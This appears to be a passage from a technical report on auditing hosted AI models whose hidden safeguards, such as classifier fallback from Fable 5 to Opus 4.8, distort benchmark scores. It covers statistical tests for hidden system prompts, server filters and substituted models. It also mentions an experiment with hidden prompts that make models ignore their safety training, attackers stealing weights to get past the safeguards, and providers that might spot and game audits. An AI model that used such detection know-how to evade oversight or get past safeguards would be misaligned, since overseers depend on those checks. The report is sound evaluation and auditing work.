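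These limits also give a range for Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered. It got 89% of them right if it refused 37.6% of the test, and all of them right if it refused 44.4%. Its overall score of 55.56% is therefore low mostly because of the refusals, although a score like that would normally suggest a model that is weak at science.

With fallback, the service got only 6.8% of the test questions wrong, so Fable 5 without its classifiers could have scored at most 6.8 points higher. Users without fallback would have received no answer to about two in five questions.

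An average over many subjects can hide a loss of this size. The same article reports that counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's overall score on the Vals Index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. A law firm could reasonably ignore that difference, but a biology company that relied on the scores would be badly misled, since Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology questions.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), published in September, covers the next version in more detail. It gives both scores for several benchmarks and the number of tasks on which a fallback model helped. The last two rows of this table follow from those figures.

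| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks run | 267 | 262 |
| Tasks with help from a fallback model | 23 | 195 |
| Score with fallback | 85.02% | 22.90% |
| Score with those tasks counted as failures | 79.03% | 10.69% |
| Successes among tasks with fallback | 16 of 23 (70%) | 32 of 195 (16%) |
| Successes among tasks without fallback | 211 of 244 (86%) | 28 of 67 (42%) |

On SRE Bench, a fallback model took part in almost three-quarters of the tasks, so only a small part of the 22.90% score reflects Fable 5.1's own performance. The 42% score on the remaining tasks is not a good estimate of its ability either, because those tasks may have been easier than the ones the classifiers flagged. The fallback models failed most of the 195 flagged tasks, unlike on GPQA Diamond, so using them could have made results much worse for the user. How much worse depends on how Fable 5.1 would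 have done on those tasks, which cannot be determined from the published results.

In an extreme case, a score reported for one model can include another model's work on every task. A chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* puts Fable 5's fallback rate on the ProgramBench benchmark at 100%. If Opus 4.8 took over at some point in every task, none of that score reflects Fable 5 alone.

### Scoring only the tasks a model finished itself

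Another approach is to set the flagged tasks aside and compare models on the rest. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long professional tasks, did this for Fable 5. Its tasks are based on projects that experts had already completed. The agent works on a virtual machine for up to five hours, using typed commands and ordinary desktop software, and passes only if it earns full credit.

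Of the 152 public tasks, Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%, Claude Code with Fable 5 passed 22.0%, and Claude Code with Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* cites the evaluators' report that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, sometimes after starting work. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 took over.

The two groups contain different tasks, so the difference of 5.2 points does not measure the effect of fallback. GPT-5.5's scores give a rough check on how hard each group was. The article compares Fable 5's 22.8% with a GPT-5.5 score of 23.8%, apparently on the same tasks. Since GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% overall, it must have passed about 24% or 25% of the tasks that Fable 5 did not finish alone. Those tasks were therefore no harder for GPT-5.5 than the others, which suggests that switching to Opus 4.8 reduced the number of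 passes. The evidence is weak, however, because if 35% of the tasks were diverted, the gap between 17.6% and 24% is about four tasks.

The combined score of 22.0% does not fit the other figures. If Fable 5 finished 65% of the tasks alone and the fallback affected 35%, the combined pass rate should be 0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6, or about 21.0%, and rounding is too small to explain the difference. A score of 22.0% would mean the fallback affected about 15% of the tasks.

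The 35% may include every task with any refusal, while the 17.6% may cover a narrower group in which Opus 4.8 did more of the work. Sun and colleagues also repeated some runs, and averaging the repeats could have changed the weights. Neither source explains the discrepancy, and the paper's main results report only the combined score.

The ranking is also uncertain. The difference between 22.0% and 24.0% is three tasks out of 152. If the tasks are a random sample of professional work, each score has a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty from sampling) of more than three points, so either system could be better.

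The pass rate also depended on the client. With Opus 4.7, it was 13.2% in Claude Code and 20.4% in Cursor. The evaluators had added tools for controlling a desktop, so these were not quite the clients that customers install. Across the whole benchmark, Sun and colleagues found that the choice of model caused about three times as much variation as the choice of client. Someone choosing a coding assistant still needs a test of the model and client together.

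### A fallback rate needs a unit

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested Fable 5 before its release with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. It recorded fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. Anthropic reported fallback in under 5% of sessions. The two figures are compatible because one counts tasks and the other counts sessions, and the work involved was different.

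| Reported fallback | What the evaluator counted | Model and test |
|---|---|---|
| About 8% | Tasks | Fable 5, Intelligence Index |
| 9% | Tasks | Fable 5, Humanity's Last Exam |
| 2% | Tasks | Fable 5, GDPval-AA |
| About 4% | Output tokens | Fable 5.1, Intelligence Index |
| About 16% | Steps | Fable, a coding test by Kilo |

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of difficult academic questions, while GDPval-AA uses tasks from ordinary professional work. Artificial Analysis found fallback more than four times as often on the exam as on GDPval-AA. A company whose staff mainly write reports should expect a rate closer to the one on GDPval-AA.

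The choice of unit matters most for coding agents, which may send dozens of requests in one session. Suppose a classifier flags the eleventh of 40 steps, and the client then stays on the fallback model. The fallback model handles 30 steps, or 75%, but the provider counts one affected session. The provider would also count one affected session if the classifier flagged only the last step and the fallback model handled 2.5% of the steps.

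Kilo, which makes a coding assistant, found in its own test that Opus handled 861 of 5,408 steps. In 53 sessions, including one with 31 steps, Opus handled every step even though the user had selected Fable. Kilo acknowledges that its tasks resembled the work that had triggered complaints, which would make the rate higher than for ordinary users.

When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1 in September, it reported the share of output tokens that came from fallback models. The fall in that share from 8% to 4% cannot show that the safeguards triggered half as often, because flagged tasks might need shorter answers than the others.

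A fallback rate can also help a reader estimate an unpublished score. With fallback, Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, more than 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8. Fallback occurred on 9% of the questions, so counting those as failures would leave a score of at least 44%. If Opus 4.8 did as well on the flagged questions as on the whole exam, that score would be about 49%, and Fable 5's lead would fall to 3 or 4 points.

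These counts cannot include interventions that leave no record, such as Fable 5's safeguard on AI development, which was still silent when Artificial Analysis and Vals AI published their results on June 9.

### Private test questions and data retention

Some evaluators could not run their tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. This is a risk for evaluators who keep their questions secret. If the questions reach a company's training data, later models may score well because they were trained on the questions.

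The ARC Prize Foundation tests abstract reasoning with visual puzzles, some of which it keeps private. Testing a commercial model requires sending private puzzles to the provider's servers, so the foundation requires the provider to agree not to keep them. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 under the retention rule and said it would publish results if it could test without handing over the questions. Other evaluators also held back private prompts.

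Keeping data for 30 days does not mean training on it, and nothing in the article suggests that Anthropic intended to. But an outside evaluator would have to trust the company on this, and cannot make a leaked question secret again. The retention rule therefore causes the most trouble for tests with private questions, which are the best protection against models that have memorized the answers.

The obstacle was temporary for some ARC tests. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, two versions of the benchmark, but has no score for the harder ARC-AGI-3. The entry gives the model's release date, June 9, but the foundation probably ran the tests later and under different terms, since it had declined at first. The current table does not show that these results were missing when customers were first deciding whether to use the model.

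### Tests with the safeguards off

A provider can test its model with the safeguards on or off. In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic says it chose between testing Mythos 5, which shows the underlying capabilities, and Fable 5, which matches what the public receives. It also says it states which one it used for each test. Section 6.2.3.2, for example, reports an audit of Fable 5 with its safeguards on.

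The labels matter most in cybersecurity. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scores far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development. Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8, because flagged work falls back to that model. While the classifiers work, the service is about as dangerous as the old model, but the new model's weights are more dangerous, which someone who saw only the Fable 5 score might not realize.

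The safeguards-off result applies if an attacker gets past the classifiers or steals the weights. Anthropic says a highly capable state attacker that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. A test of Fable 5 through the public API cannot measure what that attacker would gain.

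Even the provider can confuse the two configurations. When Anthropic revised the Fable 5 card on June 11, it changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. Anyone who had copied the original figures would have credited the results to the wrong configuration. Anthropic also corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 had done best in a simulated business test.

*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* argues that Anthropic's safeguards made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly. This is true of the underlying model for anyone without access to Mythos 5, but Vals AI and Artificial Analysis did measure the deployed service, in the form that many customers would use. The article's stronger objection is that Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time, so a score for the service may soon be out of date.

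### How test software records a fallback

An evaluator can calculate these scores only if the test software keeps the necessary records. In Claude Code, a switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 appeared as a separate event in the session log, not in the text of the answer, so an evaluator who saved only the answers would have had no record of the switch.

Inspect is a framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) for testing AI models. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains how Inspect handles Anthropic's classifiers. For each answer, Inspect records the model the evaluator requested, the model that responded and the number of requests that went to a fallback. It then adds up the fallbacks for each task, so the evaluator can sort the results and rescore the affected tasks as failures. Inspect also detects later turns that go straight to the fallback model without a new refusal.

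The total for a task covers every model call made for it, including calls to other agents and to a model that marks the answers. If the marking model triggers a fallback, the task appears in the count even if the model under test answered without one. Inspect lists each pair of requested and responding models, which usually lets the evaluator tell whether the fallback came from the marking model or the model under test.

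Without fallback, Inspect by default treats a refusal as an ordinary answer and scores it. The score is typically zero, the same as for a model that tried and failed. Evaluators who want to distinguish refusals from failed attempts can turn on an option that reports each refusal as an error. By itself, this option stops the test at the first refusal, so they also need to set Inspect to continue after errors.

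Retries can also change the result. One of Inspect's built-in agents retries a refused step three times by default, while another does not retry. If a classifier sometimes passes a request that it blocked before, the agent that retries will record fewer refusals from the same model on the same tasks.

The platform also affects what a test measures. Inspect's fallback setting works on Anthropic's own API but not on the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, where Inspect ignores it and prints a warning. An evaluator who moved a GPQA Diamond test to one of those services and missed the warning would be measuring Fable 5 with refusals counted as failures, rather than the service with fallback. Based on Vals AI's figures, this could lower the score by more than 37 points.

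The records may not always give the reason for a switch to a fallback model. UK AISI says on its Inspect page that when a fallback model answers, the API does not report the category of the original refusal. Anthropic's current documentation shows a category in the marker for each switch, so the Inspect page may describe an earlier version of the API. An evaluator who keeps the raw responses can check whether they include the category.

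Refusals partway through a task raise another scoring problem. LatchBio, which makes software for analysing biological data, tested Fable 5.1 on data analysis and found that most refusals on several of its benchmarks came after the model had started. In the median case, the model had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens before refusing. In 40% of these cases it had opened a file in a format common in single-cell biology, so the data, rather than the request, may have triggered the classifier. An evaluator who gives partial credit has to decide whether to mark the unfinished work or give it zero.

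### What a report needs to state

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government department ISED advises evaluators to specify the model or system configuration they tested, document their methods and report uncertainty. The model's name alone does not specify the configuration of an assistant with server-side constraints.

The name "Claude Fable 5" is not enough for readers of a report to know which scores to expect, because Anthropic withdrew the model after its June launch and later released it again with added safeguards. Mercor, a company that publishes benchmarks of professional work, tested both releases. The score fell from 69.67% to 50.33% on tasks that involved finding faults from a running system's records, but by only 2 points on tasks that involved connecting software systems. Scores on a separate benchmark of professional tasks barely changed. Mercor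 attributes the drop to the safeguards. This is plausible because the drop was so uneven, but other changes to the service could have contributed.

Someone who wants to repeat a test needs at least the following details.

| What to state | Why it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Surface: app, coding client, direct API or cloud host | In June 2026, Anthropic's apps switched flagged Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8, while the API refused them by default |
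| Account type and any verified access | A provider can permit work for one account that it blocks for another |
| Date of each run | Mercor's scores for the same model name fell after the second release |
| Client package version and any added tools | The client's instructions change between versions, and the evaluators of Agents' Last Exam added desktop tools |
| Model and effort setting | Artificial Analysis and Vals AI both used maximum effort, which many customers will not |
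| Fallback setting and the models allowed | Vals AI used Opus 4.8 as the fallback for Fable 5, but both Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 for Fable 5.1 |
| Scoring of refusals, including retries | Fable 5's GPQA Diamond score was 93.18% with fallback and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures |
| Number of affected tasks, and the unit | The same session can count as one affected session or as 30 affected steps |

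Evaluators who run the test with fallback and save the record for each task can publish two scores from a single run, one with fallback and one that counts refusals as failures. A run without fallback can't produce both scores because it contains no answers from the fallback model. Vals AI's September figures included two scores and a count of affected tasks, so readers can work out how much of the result came from the listed model.

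## Detecting unseen constraints from outside

An evaluator can record every client-side setting and still not know which rules the provider applied. Identifying those rules from the assistant's answers means inferring causes from their effects.

### Different causes, identical answers

Suppose the developer sends the request for a password script 20 times and gets 20 refusals. A habit from training might lead the model to refuse 95% of the time, and so might a server-added instruction. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives:

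odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if training is the cause ÷ probability of the evidence if an instruction is the cause)

The ratio in brackets is 1 here and would still be 1 after 2,000 refusals, so the developer needs an observation that is more likely under one explanation than the other.

Sometimes the answer itself shows signs of an unseen constraint. Fortune (2025) described how the R1 model on the Chinese company DeepSeek's service responded to a question about the Uyghur minority by generating paragraphs on human rights violations, which a stock message then abruptly replaced. A language model can only add text, so something outside the model must have removed those paragraphs, either on the server or in the web page's code.

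R1 also has limits of its own. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected about 10,030 English prompts that reliably led R1 to avoid a subject that other models would discuss. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before answering, but it left the reasoning empty on these prompts. It gave a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and refused in only 2.7%, so an auditor who counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of this behaviour. The behaviour persists when people run the model on their own machines, where DeepSeek's servers cannot intervene.

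Varying the question can reveal what triggers a rule but usually not where the rule is implemented. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested ten models with requests that differed only in the political figure or group they concerned. The paper acknowledges that this method cannot distinguish rules on the server from rules in the model's weights. Responses differed by political subject even among open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, which is some evidence that training contributes to the difference.

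### Changing one thing at a time

In a controlled comparison, the auditor sends the same requests to two setups that differ in one respect. With hosted AI services, other things often change as well.

| What the auditor changes | What a difference may reveal | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Client package or bare API | The effect of the client's prompt, tools and code | Different server-added text, fallback defaults or model versions |
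| Version of the client package | A change in the client's text or code | A server that treats the two versions differently |
| Type of account | A rule that depends on the account | Each account's past activity |
| Company hosting the model | A filter or setting that one host applies | Compressed weights, different software or a substituted model |
| Hosted service or local weights | Everything the service adds to the model | Local errors, or a smaller model with a similar name |

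Comparing two systems cannot reveal a rule that applies to both. For instance, if Anthropic added the same instruction to every request, comparing Claude Code with the bare API would not reveal it, because both would follow it.

For the first row, an auditor can record a request from the package and send the same text, tools and settings through the API. If the answers match, the auditor can remove one instruction at a time. If removing the security instruction lowers the refusal rate, that instruction contributes to the refusals. The auditor can compare two package versions in a similar way, but should run both on the same day, because a change on the server could otherwise look like a change in the package.

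A chat product and an API can behave very differently even under the same model name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times more often in the ChatGPT interface than through the API, where its negative behaviours were nearly twice as intense. With GPT-5, the difference was much smaller and reversed, with more negative behaviour in the chat interface.

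Differences between a model's API and chatbot scores could come from instructions, filters or different weights. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compares seven models from three providers, but acknowledges that it could not verify that the API and chatbot names in each pair referred to the same model. It also tested only one subscription tier per platform, so customers on other tiers might see a different gap.

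#### The same model through two hosts

*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) is a benchmark of questions about company annual reports. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused 20 of the questions as "high risk" through Moonshot's own API. It answered all 20 when the researchers sent identical requests through NanoGPT, an intermediary that passes them to Moonshot's servers.

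If NanoGPT did reach the same model, the difference cannot come from the weights and probably comes from a filter on Moonshot's direct route. Eight of the refused questions concerned Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Six concerned Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive, so those refusals were apparently mistakes. The 20 questions were included in the comparison because they had failed on one route, so a careful auditor would also repeat them on that route, in case the filter refuses at random.

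Only 18 of the benchmark's 23,736 attempts with Chinese companies' models (0.08%) remained as refusals in the final data. But 15 of these came from three DeepSeek models, which each refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai with the error "Content Exists Risk". The identical error suggests that the three models share a filter.

The benchmark, which covered company finances, recorded no refusals from another Chinese model, Qwen3-Max, accessed through the intermediary OpenRouter. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, also used OpenRouter to reach Qwen3-Max but got HTTP 400 errors on sensitive prompts. It attributes these errors to a filter that blocks a question before the model receives it. The benchmark's lack of refusals was therefore poor evidence of how the service handles questions about Taiwan.

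#### Hosted models and local copies

Running open weights locally removes every server-side constraint, so any limit that remains comes from the weights or from the auditor's own setup. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* applies this reasoning to tests by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese government claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for US models. TechRepublic concluded that this pattern was probably built into the model, since the weights ran locally. The tests do not measure any constraints that DeepSeek's own service would add.

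Many people who compare DeepSeek's website with a local copy are comparing two different models. The full R1 is too large for a laptop, so DeepSeek also released smaller models distilled from it. Fortune found the censorship much less consistent in these, but size and training could explain part of that difference. In an informal test, the blog Interconnected ran DeepSeek and Qwen on a laptop, on the developers' own clouds and on a third-party host, and asked one question about 1989 and one about Xi in each setting. The design is sensible, but two questions are far too few to distinguish a rule from chance.

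A model with the right weights can still behave differently if the auditor sets it up badly. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 on rented chips, it used DeepSeek's recommended settings and first reproduced the company's published result on GPQA Diamond. Matching the result on one science test makes a serious setup error unlikely, though it does not rule out every error.

An auditor cannot run a local copy of a closed model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls the boundary between trained behaviour and external filters in such models "empirically opaque". Outsiders can still find evidence of a filter. According to *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), an earlier analysis of the web page for Microsoft's Copilot chatbot suggested that a separate layer on the server had been blocking answers about elections since May 2024.

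### Testing whether two endpoints behave alike

Many differences between two endpoints are too small to notice by reading their answers. A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the endpoints behave the same, and measures how surprising the answers would be if that were true. The test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference.

The following three tests need a reference endpoint, a copy of the model in a known configuration. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares whole answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measures how typical each answer is of the reference. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses obscure facts as a fingerprint.

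| | Model equality testing | Rank-based uniformity test | Knowledge-boundary fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | Both endpoints have the same distribution of answers to the chosen prompts | Both endpoints have the same distribution of answers to any prompt | The tested endpoint departs from the stored answers no more often than the reference plausibly would |
| Statistic | How much more the answers agree within each endpoint than between them | How unevenly the tested answers rank among the reference's answers | The number of answers that differ from the stored ones |
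| Queries to the tested endpoint | About 250 | 100 | 105 to 681 questions, with up to ten in each request |
| Detection in trials | Median power of 77.4% against compressed or watermarked models | Scores of 0.858 to 0.895 out of 1 for hidden system prompts | All 155 substitutions, with no false alarms in 16 controls |
| Reference | Local weights, or earlier answers from the same API | Local weights | The provider's official API |

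#### Model equality testing

Gao and colleagues took 25 passages from Wikipedia and collected about ten continuations of each, up to 50 tokens long, from both endpoints. The test compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token. Its statistic, a version of the maximum mean discrepancy, is:

agreement within the reference's answers + agreement within the API's answers − 2 × agreement between the two

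Suppose two reference answers match at 20 of 50 positions on average, two API answers match at 22, and a reference answer and an API answer match at 15. Before scaling, the statistic is 20 + 22 − 2 × 15 = 12. It would be close to zero if the endpoints behaved alike. To judge whether 12 is surprisingly large, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle the labels "reference" and "API" and recalculate the statistic. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value of 12 or more, the test rejects the null hypothesis.

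Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's open-weight Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from the Llama model at both of two common levels of numerical precision. The test flagged 11. One Perplexity endpoint differed from the Llama model it was supposed to serve about as much as that model differed from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later found the method less reliable. Its power to detect compressed versions of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, roughly what a test at the 5% level would flag by chance. Copies of the same model could also differ considerably, even at a reputable host such as Together.ai, which had passed every test by Gao and colleagues. Liang disclosed that he is a co-founder of Together, and the researchers did not share the results with any provider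 before publication.

#### The rank-based test and hidden prompts

Zhu and colleagues send each prompt once to the tested endpoint and 100 times to a local copy of the model. They use the local copy to score every answer by how far down its list of likely next tokens each chosen token was. For each prompt, they calculate a rank, which is the share of local answers that score lower than the endpoint's answer, breaking ties at random. If the two models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1.

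The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures departures from an even spread. With the *n* ranks sorted from lowest to highest, and *r*₍ᵢ₎ the *i*th of them, it is:

*ω*² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎]²

With 100 perfectly even ranks, *ω*² is about 0.0008. If a hidden instruction made every answer so unusual that all the ranks were 1, *ω*² would be 33.3. At the 5% level, the test rejects the null hypothesis when *ω*² is above roughly 0.46.

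In an experiment directly relevant to server-added instructions, the researchers secretly gave two open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, system prompts meant to make them ignore their safety training. They varied the share of requests that got the hidden prompt from none to all and averaged the detection rate over that range. The rank test scored between 0.858 and 0.895, and model equality testing scored between 0.753 and 0.816. For comparison, a test that detected the prompt only when it was in at least 11% of requests, and always did so then, would score 0.89.

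This is good evidence that a test can detect hidden text without seeing it, but the hidden prompts were an easy case because they changed the model's whole manner in ordinary conversations. An instruction to refuse one kind of exploit would leave nearly all those conversations unchanged, so the auditor would need to ask about exploits to have much chance of detecting it.

Zhu and colleagues also compared hosted models with local copies. The table gives the share of repeated tests that found a difference. The researchers treated any share above 50% as significant.

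| Model and location | Rank-based test | Model equality testing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, local on another chip | 9.4% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Nebius | 96.2% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Novita | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Mistral 7B, local on another chip | 5.8% | 13.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Hugging Face | 18.8% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B, local on another chip | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Nebius | 31.2% | 43.2% |

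The local copies on another chip are a useful control because they show that changing the hardware alone rarely triggers either test. Llama behaved differently on Nebius and Novita, according to both tests.

#### The knowledge-boundary fingerprint

Models tend to agree on famous facts and to guess at very obscure ones. For some facts between these extremes, one model repeats the same answer, even a wrong one, while other models often give something else. Fang and colleagues collect numerical questions about such facts. For example, an auditor might ask for the height of a little-known mountain and keep the question only if the reference model answers consistently.

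The auditor then asks the reference the same questions again to measure how often its answers contradict its earlier ones. From that rate, the auditor calculates an upper limit, *p*₀, with 99% confidence. If *k* of the tested endpoint's *n* usable answers are mismatches, the auditor calculates the probability of getting at least *k* mismatches when each answer has probability *p*₀ of being one. The auditor reports a difference if the result is below 5%.

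Claude Sonnet 4.6 contradicted itself on about three of its 224 questions (1.3%), which gives a *p*₀ of about 4.4%. If all 224 answers from another endpoint were usable, the test would need at least 16 mismatches, or about 7%, to report a difference.

The method is meant to catch resellers who advertise an expensive model and serve a cheaper one, so it should ignore harmless changes to prompts and settings. In trials with different role instructions, temperatures (how random the answers are) and added documents, it caught all 60 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 30 controls. Model equality testing also caught all 60, but raised false alarms in 29 of the 30 controls.

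This stability makes the fingerprint a poor detector of server-added instructions. The fingerprint also leaves missing and unreadable answers out of the count, so a classifier could block some of the questions without adding a mismatch. It is more useful for ruling out a substituted model. If the fingerprint matches but another test finds a difference, the cause is more likely to be a different prompt or setting than a different model.

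#### Testing an assistant's actions

A coding assistant acts through tools, so an auditor can also compare its choices of tool. *AgentProv* (2026) gives an agent a fixed set of situations, records how often it picks each option, and computes the squared distance between these frequencies and those of a reference. Suppose that in one situation the reference chooses three tools 80%, 15% and 5% of the time, and the tested service chooses them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The squared distance is 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.065. With enough samples, this method can detect any difference in the choice of tools, but it cannot detect a rule that changes only what the assistant writes.

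### A difference without a cause

A rejection can be misleading. Model equality testing found a difference every time for Mistral on Hugging Face, but the cause was only a missing space at the start of each answer, which misaligned the characters. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21.1%.

A model's answers can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. A host may compress the weights to save money, add a watermark or run the model with the wrong settings. When Gao and colleagues wrote their paper, only two of the nine providers had disclosed changes that could affect the distribution of answers.

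Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms. Six of the seven flagged endpoints were advertised as Claude. They say that finding the causes would require independent evidence. They also found seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices. Their method flagged the cheaper version on five of these platforms and the more expensive version on one. This makes cost-cutting a plausible explanation, but it does not establish what the cheaper version was.

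After a rejection, an auditor can return to controlled comparison by adding a suspected instruction to the reference. If the difference disappears, that instruction is a good candidate. Other instructions could have the same effect, so this does not recover the provider's exact words. Asking the model for its prompt can suggest candidates, but its answer may be false.

### How many requests an auditor needs

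If a rule acts on a share *p* of requests, the chance of meeting it at least once in *n* independent requests is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the auditor therefore needs:

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

Anthropic estimates that Fable 5's hidden safeguard affects 0.03% of traffic, so *p* = 0.0003 and the auditor needs 9,985 random requests. If the auditor instead writes a test set in which the safeguard acts on 10% of requests, 29 requests are enough.

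The first figure depends on a random sample of all customers' traffic, which no outsider can draw. Because the safeguard targeted a few AI developers, an AI company could have encountered it within a morning, while an auditor who sent 9,985 ordinary programming questions might have had almost no chance of doing so.

By the same formula, an auditor who sees no blocks in 299 requests can be 95% confident that visible blocks affect less than about 1% of similar requests. This is weak evidence about requests on other subjects.

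Choosing requests well can greatly reduce the number an audit needs. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) measured how unequally a hate-speech detector treated different social groups. Their method picked the comments on which two models of the detector's possible behaviour disagreed most. It reached the target accuracy with 144 queries on average, compared with 5,956 for sampling that only balanced the groups. In a second case, it needed 340 queries instead of 1,748. These audits measured bias, so the same savings may not apply to safety rules, but the reason for choosing informative queries is the same.

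#### Meeting a rule and recognizing it

An auditor can discover a rule from a single visibly blocked request, but has to infer a silent intervention from a drop in quality over many requests.

Suppose a model normally solves 80% of the tasks in a test set, but only 50% when a silent rule weakens its answer. If the rule acts on 10% of the tasks, the overall success rate falls from 80% to 77%. The number of tasks needed on each of two endpoints, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, is approximately:

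*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level.

| Share of tasks on which the rule acts | Requests for a 95% chance of meeting it | Tasks per endpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the drop |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 36 |
| 10% | 29 | About 2,940 |
| 0.03% | 9,985 | About 310 million |

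With the targeted test set, the auditor will probably trigger the rule within 29 requests but needs about 100 times as many requests to notice its effect. The calculation also assumes that the auditor has an unaffected endpoint for comparison. At a rate of 0.03%, no outside test of general quality could realistically detect the rule.

### Why outside tests remain uncertain

Constraints are hardest to detect in closed models, because the public has no copy of the model without them. An auditor can compare new answers with earlier ones from the same API, which may reveal a change but not a constraint that was already there. A cloud host may offer a second endpoint for comparison, but the provider could apply the same constraints to both.

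A model may refuse a question in one conversation and answer it in another, even when its configuration stays the same. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked each of 145 questions in 100 separate conversations and randomized the order. DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time in Chinese, while GPT-4o never refused. If a model has a 36% chance of refusing a question, an auditor who asks it 100 times will usually get between 27 and 45 refusals. An auditor who asks only once could wrongly conclude that the model always refuses or always answers.

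Pan and Xu caution that their comparison does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. Repeating the questions made the refusal rates more precise, but the models still differed in many other ways.

Running many tests also produces false alarms. An auditor who tested 31 unchanged endpoints once each at the 5% significance level would expect to flag one or two of them. Gao and colleagues used a 1% level and repeated each test ten times, so chance is unlikely to explain the 11 endpoints they flagged.

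A rule may change before the auditor has enough data. For example, a two-week study of Fable 5 that began at its launch would have mixed answers from before and after Anthropic made the hidden safeguard visible. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that tracks refusals by date and topic and so can show when behaviour changed. But OpenAI offers no direct API to the ChatGPT website, so AI Watchman imitates the site by combining OpenAI's moderation service with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. It could miss a rule that exists only on the website.

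An auditor comparing two setups can switch between them in random order, so that a change on the server affects both about equally. Each request should start a new conversation, because sticky routing could otherwise let one flagged request affect the next. A large study can be expensive, since some providers charge for certain refusals.

The provider might also recognize the test. A program that sends the same 25 prompts ten times each does not look like a normal customer, and a dishonest provider could treat those requests differently. Zhu and colleagues reduce this risk by using real conversations and sending each prompt once, while Fang and colleagues generate new questions for each reference. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge they have not tested their method against a provider who knows exactly how it works.

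A provider can single out an auditor's account without being dishonest. If an auditor sends hundreds of questions about exploits, an ordinary abuse monitor might flag the account, and the provider might then apply stricter rules to it. Later results would reflect how the service treats a suspicious customer. A well-known evaluator with verified access might instead be blocked less often than the public.

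New accounts do not fully solve this, because a provider may use account trust signals to treat a customer with no history differently from an established one. Volunteers could run the same small set of requests from their own accounts, which would show how much the results vary between real customers. However, providers may restrict automated use of their websites, so such a study could need permission.

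## Evidence that only the provider can supply

An outside auditor would have needed thousands of well-chosen requests to notice Fable 5's silent safeguard, whereas Anthropic could have counted every time it activated. Providers can share this kind of information in several forms, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Form of evidence | What it establishes | What users must still take on trust | Who provides it today |
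|---|---|---|---|
| A notice on each response | A safeguard acted on this request | No other rule acted silently | Anthropic and OpenAI, for some safeguards |
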